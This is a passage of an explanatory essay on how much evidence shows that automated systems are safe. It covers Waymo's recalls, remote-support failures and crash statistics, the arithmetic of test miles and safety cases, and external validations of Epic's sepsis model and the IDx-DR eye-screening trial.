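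A year later, NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents under review had occurred after Waymo completed the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The district's proposal would have paused Waymo's service for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. Even so, pausing until the update was shown to work would have been the better choice, because a pause can be enforced with a clock and works whatever the cause of the fault.

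The November recall over police hand signals followed a collision on 8 May 2026. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a Waymo stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. If this account is right, the car treated the instruction as cancelled once it could no longer see the officer. Uber's software in Tempe had made a similar mistake when it erased a pedestrian's tracking history. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed an update on 6 November.

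### Remote support and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo employs remote agents who guide a car when its software is uncertain about what to do. Their help made the service look less dependent on people than it was. This dependence became apparent on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a power outage. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and cars that waited for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and sent the cars back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive.

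A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and that each answer takes 30 seconds. Twenty agents can answer 2,400 requests an hour, more than twice the 1,000 they receive. Then the power fails, and each car needs an answer after every 12 minutes of driving. The agents can answer each car only once every 25 minutes, so a car drives for 12 minutes and then waits at a junction for 13. At any moment, about half the fleet is blocking a road.

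Most safety calculations for backups assume that they won't all be needed at once. A power cut, flood or earthquake makes many cars request help at the same time, and it may also disrupt the mobile network they use to do so. The operating limits of a driverless service therefore have to include the number of cars per remote agent and how long a car can safely wait. A company can stay within these limits by hiring more agents, running fewer cars or reducing the number of requests. Waymo chose at least the last option, with an update that gives its cars more information about regional power cuts.

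The order in which agents answer the taxis can matter too. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, notes that some of the stranded taxis were blocking others. Agents who treat each car separately may tell one to move while the car in front is still waiting for an answer.

Agents also make mistakes. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote agent about whether the bus's signals were active. The NTSB found that the agent, in Michigan, answered "No" and the car drove past the extended stop arms. For hazards like this, Waymo could require a second agent to agree before the car drives on, although that would take more of the agents' time.

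### What the law requires

Regulators increasingly make the operational design domain (ODD) part of a legal approval:

- **European Union.** Under a 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, manufacturers must describe the ODD, and the vehicle must recognise when it is about to leave it and bring itself to a safe state. Germany also requires approval of the particular area in which a driverless service runs.
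- **Britain.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 ties the assessment of a self-driving vehicle to the places and circumstances in which it is meant to drive itself. It also makes a company answerable for how the vehicle drives. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in 2027.
- **China.** National pilot rules from 2023 require manufacturers to define the ODD and confine the vehicles to approved areas. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved two Level 3 cars, one for up to 50 km/h in traffic jams in Chongqing and the other for up to 80 km/h in Beijing, each on specified roads.
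- **United States.** NHTSA doesn't approve driving systems in advance, so permits are a matter for the states. California makes companies declare the ODD and certify that their cars can't drive themselves outside it.

These rules deal well with cars that drive outside their limits, but most of Waymo's incidents happened within those limits. A company can truthfully declare that its cars drive on freeways without knowing how they will behave when a lane is closed.

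California can now respond more precisely than it could in 2023, when it suspended Cruise's permits altogether. Rules that the DMV adopted in April 2026 let it impose targeted restrictions on a fleet, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The DMV could therefore bar Waymo from freeways while allowing the rest of its service to continue.

To return its robotaxis to California freeways, Waymo has to provide evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Until then, it can keep testing there with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV will have to decide how much evidence is enough, knowing that Waymo was satisfied with its software in June.

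## How much testing shows that a driverless car is safe enough

The most direct way to test whether a driverless car is safe enough is to let it drive and count the crashes. Measuring its death rate this way takes a great many miles, because Americans drive about 92 million miles for each person killed. A fleet no safer than human drivers could easily cover tens of millions of miles without a death.

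### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far is far enough. If deaths occur at random at an average rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−λn). For 95% confidence, the distance must be so long that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without a death. The human rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so

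e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives n = ln(20) / λ = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Each death along the way lengthens the distance, as the same kind of calculation shows:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed (millions) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 |
| 1 | 435 |
| 2 | 578 |
| 3 | 711 |

These distances are valid only if the testers choose one before they start. A company that keeps driving until the figures look good has more than a 5% chance of passing an unsafe car.

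The human rate also depends on what one counts. Driverless Future, a blog, objected that RAND should have counted fatal crashes, not deaths. It gives 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes, so the change would add about 9% to the required test distance. Waymo describes a larger correction that would shorten it. The average crash reported to US police involves 1.8 vehicles, and a company has to count every crash that one of its cars is in. A fair comparison therefore uses the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes per mile, which is higher than the number of crashes per mile.

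### Proving a 20% improvement

It takes much longer to show that a fleet is slightly better than human drivers. Suppose its true death rate is lower than the human rate *H* by a share *A*. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the distance comes to

n = (1 − A) × (z₁ + z₂)² / (A² × H)

z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and z₂ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For a 20% improvement, *A* is 0.2 and the required distance is 11.3 billion miles. Testers who accept a 50% chance of missing the improvement can set z₂ to zero and stop after 5 billion miles. Because the formula divides by *A*², small improvements are impractical to prove this way, and a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

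Large improvements are much easier to detect, but the formula becomes unreliable for them. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. For an 80% improvement, the formula requires 177 million miles, over which only 0.4 deaths would be expected. Using exact probabilities raises the requirement to about 580 million miles with at most two deaths.

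### Failures too rare for any test

No practical amount of testing can show that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophe in a billion flight hours. By the formula for a test without failures, a single computer would have to run for about 340,000 years, or 10,000 computers for 34 years. Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and also examined two apparent shortcuts.

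One method is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. At that pace, 23 fixes would be enough for a flight-control program, but the last bug would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

The second shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority's answer. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, that is about one failure in 90 million hours. Without independence, the system could fail as often as once in about 90 hours. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often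 than independence would predict. Nobody can test for independence at very low failure rates, because they would have to wait too long for joint failures to occur.

Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only fairly modest reliability can be claimed on scientific grounds. Cars are a borderline case. At 25 mph, human driving causes about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours, and a fleet of thousands of cars can measure a rate that low within a few years. But it can do so only after deployment, and Kalra and Paddock's main point was that nobody could drive the necessary distance beforehand.

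### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in four steps:

1. It takes its own crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, whoever was at fault.
2. It takes human crashes from police records for the same areas, leaving out freeways.
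3. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.
4. It raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that nobody reports to the police.

The intervals below, and the counts in the first three rows, are calculated from Waymo's published figures and treat the human rates as exact.

| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
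|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Chance can't explain any of these differences. Waymo does best at junctions, where it had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. It does least well in rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169.

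It is not yet clear whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* gives the US rate for 2024 as 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its rate is lower, a fleet would need to drive 250 million miles without a death, and Waymo has driven just far enough to meet that standard if nobody has died. If one of the three crashes in the top row was fatal, the distance needed rises to 395 million miles. The national rate is also a poor standard for city streets, since it includes freeways and country roads.

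Quartz (2026) put the total at just over 220 million miles in March, so the fleet was adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace, the fleet would reach 580 million miles, enough to confirm an 80% improvement, around the start of 2028.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's own staff did most of this work, and Scanlon and colleagues are all employees. They themselves call for independent oversight, and note that only one company has published enough data for a rigorous analysis. Anyone can download Waymo's mileage and crash list, and journals have reviewed the method. The reinsurer Swiss Re also worked with Waymo to study liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest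 cars.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares only the mix of crash types, so it doesn't need mileage data. It covers every company that reports to NHTSA. Its results agree with Waymo's large reductions in crashes at junctions and in single-vehicle crashes, but they only partly confirm those reductions because the mix of crash types doesn't show how often a fleet crashes.

The human injury rate may also be too high. Without the allowance for unreported injuries, Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82% to 74%. The weighting by neighbourhood could matter more, because the human injury rate is more than three times as high where Waymo drives in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, since the traffic data are yearly averages. But to eliminate the reduction in injuries, these errors together would have to overstate the human rate more than fivefold, which is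 hard to believe.

Waymo's cars also sometimes drive empty, which can reduce injuries even if the cars crash just as often. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag went off fell by the same 82%.

The comparison's more serious limits are its omissions. It covers city streets but not freeways, where Waymo's cars entered closed lanes in 2026. It counts a crash only if the Waymo made contact, so it misses crashes in which a driver swerves around a stalled taxi and hits something else. The same rule applies to human drivers, but they don't stall in groups when traffic lights fail. The figures also exclude delays to ambulances, and cases where a car illegally passes a school bus without hurting anyone.

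### When the software, the city or the weather changes

The 271 million miles also cover many versions of the software. A strict statistician would restart the count after every update, since the updated car may behave differently. At four million miles a week, each version would need to drive for more than a year without a death, and Waymo would have replaced it long before then.

Waymo defends combining the software versions by pointing out that studies of automatic braking combine systems from several manufacturers. Its cars appear to have improved. An earlier count on its website had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million, and the 200 million miles since then added 46, or 0.23 per million. If the two counts are comparable, the combined rate makes the current software look less safe than it is. But the combined rate could also conceal a bad update, because a version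 that doubled the injury rate for 10 million miles would add only about seven injury crashes to the 183.

A driverless fleet's record in a new city is also too short at first to show much. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in its first 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, but average human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time. The Atlanta record by itself is therefore almost no evidence that the cars are safe there, and confidence that they are depends on Atlanta being similar enough to Waymo's other cities.

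Part of the difference between cities is easy to calculate from separate estimates for each situation, like those of Herd and colleagues. Each estimate is weighted by how often the situation occurs in the city. Suppose a fleet has 0.6 injury crashes per million miles on dry roads and 3 in rain. In a city where 5% of the miles are wet, its overall rate is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.72. In a city where 30% are wet, the same fleet's rate is 1.32. This method works only for situations the fleet has already driven in. Waymo's five cities have no appreciable snow, so reweighting its miles can't produce an estimate for a winter in Minneapolis.

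Insurers have a similar difficulty when they price a policy for a fleet that moves to a new area. Their usual method, credibility weighting, starts from the old claims record and gives the new one more weight as it grows. This is a sensible way to set a premium because an insurer can correct a wrong price the next year, but a regulator who approves a fleet this way can't undo any deaths that result from a mistake.

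A company that wants to apply safety evidence from one place or software version to another would first have to list what differs, including road layouts, weather, local driving habits and every changed part of the software. For each difference, the company needs either a good reason why it doesn't matter or a test aimed at it. Waymo's school-bus failures showed that the tests also have to cover parts of the software that nobody changed. After that, the company can start with a few cars, and with a person behind the wheel if the road type is new.

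### Safer than whom

Even perfect statistics wouldn't settle how safe is safe enough, because people disagree about the standard.

The average driver is the easiest standard to measure, but the average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes. The overall death rate is 1.09 per 100 million miles, so if drunk drivers cover only a small share of the miles, the rate for everyone else is about 0.59 × 1.09 = 0.64. A car 20% safer than average would have a rate of 0.87, so a sober driver who switched to it would take on more risk.

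Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard, the safety of "careful and competent" human drivers. Nobody records how many miles such people drive, so there is no crash rate to compare with. Waymo uses simulation to compare its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. In a related study, it reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful, but it concerns crashes that people cause, so it can't reveal accidents that only a computer would cause, such as when the Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath it.

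A third standard is lower total risk, which also depends on how much people travel. Waymo says its service would have to increase total driving by over 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. That figure seems to be a mistake that understates the safety margin. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, the taxis would have to drive about 4.6 extra miles for every human-driven mile they replace before injury crashes rose. But a taxi ride that replaces a train journey adds risk, because it removes no human driving.

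Total risk can also fall while the risk to one group rises. Suppose 100 people a year die on a city's roads, 60 of them in cars and 40 on foot. If driverless cars reduce the deaths in cars to 20 and raise those on foot to 50, the total falls by 30 but ten more pedestrians die. A fourth standard therefore requires that no group bears an unreasonable risk. Waymo's figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are reassuring, but they are too coarse to show the risk to children or wheelchair users, whom a detector may recognise less reliably.

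The best minimum requirement is the fourth standard combined with lower total risk. A company should also have to fix a known, dangerous fault even if its overall record is excellent, just as a bus driver who has prevented crashes must still stop at red lights.

### The argument for deploying early

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves used a model to compare allowing driverless cars in the United States once they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all their scenarios, in some cases more than half a million over the following decades. The argument for early deployment depends on five premises.

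1. **Waiting costs lives.** Human driving killed 39,345 people in the United States in 2024, about 108 a day. This is true, but a car can prevent deaths only on the miles it takes over. All of Waymo's driving so far amounts to less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year.
2. **Regulators can tell that the car is 10% safer.** By Kalra and Paddock's formula, this would take about 51 billion miles. A regulator who means to approve a car that is 10% safer could approve one that is 10% more dangerous.
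3. **The cars keep improving after release.** Waymo's airbag figures support this. But companies can also learn from test cars with a person behind the wheel, and updates sometimes make things worse.
4. **Early crashes don't turn the public against the technology.** Suppose driverless cars take over 10% of driving. Cars that are 10% safer save about 390 lives a year, or 2,000 in five years. Cars that are 90% safer save 3,500 a year. If anger over early deaths keeps the better cars off the road for just one year, it costs more lives than the five-year head start saved. Cruise lost its permits within a month of one terrible crash.
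5. **Lives saved in one group make up for lives lost in another.** Passengers choose to get into the car, while people crossing the street don't. Many people would refuse this trade even if the total improved.

Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives in the United States by 2017, and that airbags killed 320 people by 2009. Early designs were dangerous for some occupants, such as those sitting out of position. Many more people would have died if carmakers had waited for a perfect airbag, but the lives saved were no reason to leave the design alone, and engineers changed it.

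The second premise is weakest when a car is only slightly better than human drivers, and it matters much less when the car is far better. Waymo's measured reduction in injuries on the streets of its present cities is so large that waiting for proof of fewer deaths would probably do more harm than good. This conclusion does not extend to freeways or snow, where there is no comparable record.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

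Since no company can have such a record before it starts, the first decision to deploy must rest on other evidence. Under UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles that the US safety organisation UL first published in 2020, the developer assembles this evidence in a safety case. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives an argument and evidence for each. The standard contains long lists of hazards and topics to consider, and requires an independent assessment. It doesn't prescribe a number of test miles or an acceptable death rate.

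For a taxi service, part of the case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car rarely injures anyone in ordinary traffic | Fleet mileage, supervised at first | A rising injury rate |
| It copes with rare dangers, such as a person under the car | Design analysis, simulation, track tests | A new kind of incident |
| It stays within its operating limits | Tests of maps and weather rules | A car on a flooded road |
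| Remote agents answer in time | Staffing calculations, drills | Long queues during a power cut |
| An update hasn't broken anything | Repeated tests, gradual release | An old fault that returns |

The last column corresponds to what UL 4600 calls safety performance indicators, measurements that show during operation whether a claim is still true. They let a company react before anyone is hurt. A single car in a closed lane is enough to disprove the claim that the cars recognise closures, though it is no use for estimating a death rate.

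Track and simulation tests can show that a car is unsafe much more reliably than they can show that it is safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a University of Michigan track (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, 2026). It had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for, and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. A few days of testing can expose a system that bad without endangering anyone, but a system that passes could still be several times worse than a person at something the testers didn't think of.

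If an assessor added such simulation results to the road miles, the conclusion would depend mostly on how many miles the assessor counted them as, which nobody can measure. Counting them as 200 million miles without a death, for example, would mean the fleet needed only another 75 million. Herd and colleagues note that in practice developers use numbers for selected components and reasoned argument for the rest.

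Waymo uses its mileage in much this way. It says it decides whether to release a new version based on its safety case, then uses the crash comparison to check whether the process worked. The results for injuries on city streets were very good. But Waymo sets its own criteria for release, and people who want to launch a service are likely to find their own arguments convincing. An outside assessor should therefore see the incidents that count against each claim as well as the evidence for it, and have the power to delay a release.

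## A sepsis alarm and an eye-screening system in hospitals and clinics

Waymo publishes its mileage and its crash list, so outsiders can check its claims. When hundreds of US hospitals began using the Epic Sepsis Model, nobody outside the company that made it had properly tested it. Epic Systems, which sells electronic patient records, designed the model to warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. The maker of IDx-DR, a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, tested it in ordinary doctors' practices before clinics began using it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, then authorised it for one disease, one group of patients and one model of camera.

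### A model that warns of sepsis

In sepsis, the body reacts so strongly to an infection that its organs start to fail. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The early symptoms are vague and treatment works best when it starts quickly, so a reliable warning could save many lives.

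Epic released the first version of its model in 2018. It was a penalised logistic regression, a learned component but a much simpler one than a neural network. It takes measurements *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on from a patient's record, multiplies each by a weight, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

An algorithm fits *b* and the weights to the records of past patients. "Penalised" means that the algorithm also keeps the weights small, to avoid learning chance patterns. Anyone with the weights can recalculate a score by hand. The model's problems came from the data and the lack of outside testing, and a neural network could have had the same problems.

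### The Michigan validation of 2021

External validation means testing a model on data from places that did not supply its training data. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, did this with the records of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Their definition of sepsis combined the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) with another existing definition, which required a diagnostic code for sepsis, two signs of inflammation and one failing organ, all within six hours.

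The model calculated a score every 15 minutes, and a score of 6 or more triggered an alert. The fourth row below is calculated from the others.

| Hospital stays | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 38,455 | |
| With sepsis | 2,552 | 7% of all stays |
| With an alert | 6,971 | 18% of all stays |
| With sepsis and an alert | 843 | 33% of sepsis cases |
| With sepsis but no alert | 1,709 | 67% of sepsis cases |
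| With sepsis and an alert, but without timely antibiotics | 183 | 7% of sepsis cases |

The last row matters most to a hospital, because an alert is of little use if doctors are already treating the patient. Staff would have had to check about 38 patients with alerts to find one whom doctors had not treated in time.

Epic had reported much better accuracy, with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83, compared with the 0.63 that Wong and colleagues found. AUROC, the usual measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

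Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan study, blamed Epic's definition of sepsis rather than a calculation error. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on such data learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, so it can't be expected to find the cases they miss. The first version of Epic's model even used antibiotics as an input. Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

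Researchers at Michigan later tested this explanation by using only the scores from before treatment began. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model then couldn't tell high-risk from low-risk patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than guessing.

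### The share of alerts that are right

At Michigan, only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. This share depends on three quantities. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert, here 33%. Prevalence is the share of patients who have sepsis, here 6.6%. The false-alarm rate is the share of patients without sepsis who trigger an alert, here 6,128 of 35,903, or 17.1%. Then

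share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

Among 1,000 patients, for example, 66 have sepsis, and 22 of those trigger an alert. Another 160 alerts come from the 934 patients without sepsis, so 22 of the 182 alerts, or 12%, are correct.

The same model with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate would do very differently where sepsis is rarer or more common:

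| Patients with sepsis | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4% |
| 6.6% | 12% |
| 15% | 25% |

The false-alarm rate at Michigan would have to fall from 17.1% to 2.3% for half the alerts to be right. Nurses who find that seven out of eight alerts are wrong will probably respond more slowly to the correct one. Designers of automatic braking face the same problem with stopped cars.

### Why performance changes between hospitals

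*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the first version, covering 922,754 patients, and found an average AUROC of 0.65. The average means little, because 99.7% of the variation between the results reflected real differences rather than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external results have ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

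Some of this is distribution shift. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Someone with cancer and kidney disease may have abnormal blood results every day, so it is harder for a model to detect when an infection makes them worse.

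A hospital's mix of patients also affects the AUROC. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version of the model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. The overall AUROC was 0.89. But in 68% of visits the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Ranking them below seriously ill patients is easy, and it raises the AUROC. Among patients whom the emergency department admitted to hospital, the AUROC was only 0.75. A hospital with a busy emergency department can therefore report a higher AUROC than a specialist centre, even if the model works equally well at both for patients sick enough to be admitted.

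Working habits also matter. A model can use a blood result only after someone has ordered the test and the laboratory has entered the result, and hospitals differ in how soon both steps happen.

### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Each health system can also adjust the model to its own past patients. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2025 validation in one emergency department, which found an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the first version.

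Wong, Currey and colleagues then tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To compare the health systems fairly, they set the alert threshold in each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Alert threshold | Alerts that are right | Median warning before sepsis |
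|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

The second version beat the first in all of these health systems. But if Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer. Each health system needs its own threshold, even after adjusting the model to its patients. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find each patient who will develop sepsis within 12 hours.

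These figures also leave out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, because early scores vary too much. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition within that hour and without a blood count. If the model triggers an alert for 60% of the remaining 70%, it detects 42% of all cases. Epic is right to set this limit, but hospital staff who read only the headline figure may not realise how many patients it excludes.

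The four health systems were using the alerts while Wong and colleagues measured them, which could make the model look better than it is. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient who doesn't need them but has a failing organ, the false alarm counts as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found that the number of sepsis cases didn't change after the new model came into use, so this effect was probably small.

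Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem with a silent test. The model calculated scores for 198,494 visits, but no clinician saw them. They then compared the same scores with three definitions of sepsis, using a threshold that balances missed cases against false alarms:

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Alerts that are right | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | research, and training this model | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11% | 3.4 hours |
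| SEP-1 | reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 7% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | public-health statistics | 2.0% | 0.85 | 6% | 1.4 hours |

Experts disagree about who has sepsis, so even the diagnoses treated as correct in the test data are uncertain. Dutta and colleagues conclude that the new version, unlike the old one, works about as well before doctors recognise sepsis as after. Their results are slightly less reassuring. When they used only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The alerts also became more precise, so this comparison may partly reflect a different mix of patients.

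There is still no good evidence that the alerts save lives. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% once an alert based on the model was in use. But hospitals that look harder for sepsis also find milder cases. If 20 of 100 patients die, and staff then start counting 50 mild cases who would have survived anyway, the death rate falls from 20% to 13% even though the same number of people die.

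Hospitals should do what Mass General Brigham did and run the model silently on their own patients before switching on the alerts. This costs little compared with a drug trial, and it doesn't put patients at risk because no one sees the scores. Many hospitals evidently choose not to do it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version of the model, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

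### IDx-DR and its trial

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and more than 24,000 Americans lose their sight to this condition, diabetic retinopathy, each year. Doctors can treat it if they find it early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. The IDx-DR system lets a family doctor's staff do the screening. On 11 April 2018 the FDA announced that it had authorised IDx-DR, the first system it allowed to make a diagnostic decision without a clinician interpreting the image.

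Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe how a screening works:

1. An operator takes two photographs of each eye.
2. One part of the software checks that they show the right area and are sharp and well lit.
3. If they aren't good enough, the operator tries again. After three failed attempts, the patient gets eye drops that widen the pupils, and the operator may make three more.
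4. Separate detectors, most of them neural networks, look for particular signs of the disease, such as bleeding and fatty deposits.
5. Another learned component combines their findings into a result. The patient either has more than mild retinopathy and needs a specialist, or doesn't and should return in 12 months.

The image check in the second step is a runtime monitor with an easy fallback, because staff can usually photograph the patient again, whereas an aircraft on final approach can't pause for another image.

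The trial took place in 2017 at ten primary-care practices, with 900 people who had diabetes but no known retinopathy. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. To determine who had retinopathy, professional photographers used another camera to take wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and also took scans that show swelling. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded the results without knowing what IDx-DR had found. The company paid for the trial and employed some of the paper's authors, but an outside firm locked the software and denied the company access to it until the trial ended.

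| | Disease according to experts | No disease according to experts |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR found disease | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR found no disease | 25 | 556 |
| IDx-DR gave no result | 10 | 23 |

Among the 819 people who got a result, the system found 173 of 198 cases, a sensitivity of 87%. It cleared 556 of the 621 people without the disease, or 90%. It found every case with worse than moderate damage to the blood vessels. In earlier studies that used the same standard, eye doctors who examined patients directly found between 33% and 73% of cases.

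Abràmoff and colleagues write that the sensitivity exceeded the target of 85%. The estimate did, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 82% to 91%, so the true sensitivity could be below the target. Formally, the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%, which it did comfortably.

An almost identical version had found 97% of cases in a laboratory test. The photographs in that test were better, and the experts and the software judged the same ones, so neither could detect swelling that shows only in a three-dimensional image. If the FDA had relied on the laboratory test, it would have expected the system to miss 3% of cases instead of 13%.

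### How the permitted use matched the trial

IDx-DR's intended use, the medical counterpart of a car's operational design domain (ODD), is narrow. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* authorises the system for adults who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with the Topcon NW400 camera. Further limits appear in the warnings and instructions, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the whole decision, reproduces. Nearly all of them correspond to something in the trial:

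| Limit | What happened in the trial |
|---|---|
| Adults with diabetes | Participants were 22 to 84 years old and all had diabetes. |
| No earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | The trial admitted only such people. |
| No symptoms such as blurred vision | The trial excluded people with symptoms. |
| Topcon NW400 camera only | IDx-DR received all its pictures from this model. |
| Operators complete the standard training | All operators had the same four-hour course. |
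| No result from poor photographs | The software refused them in the trial too. |
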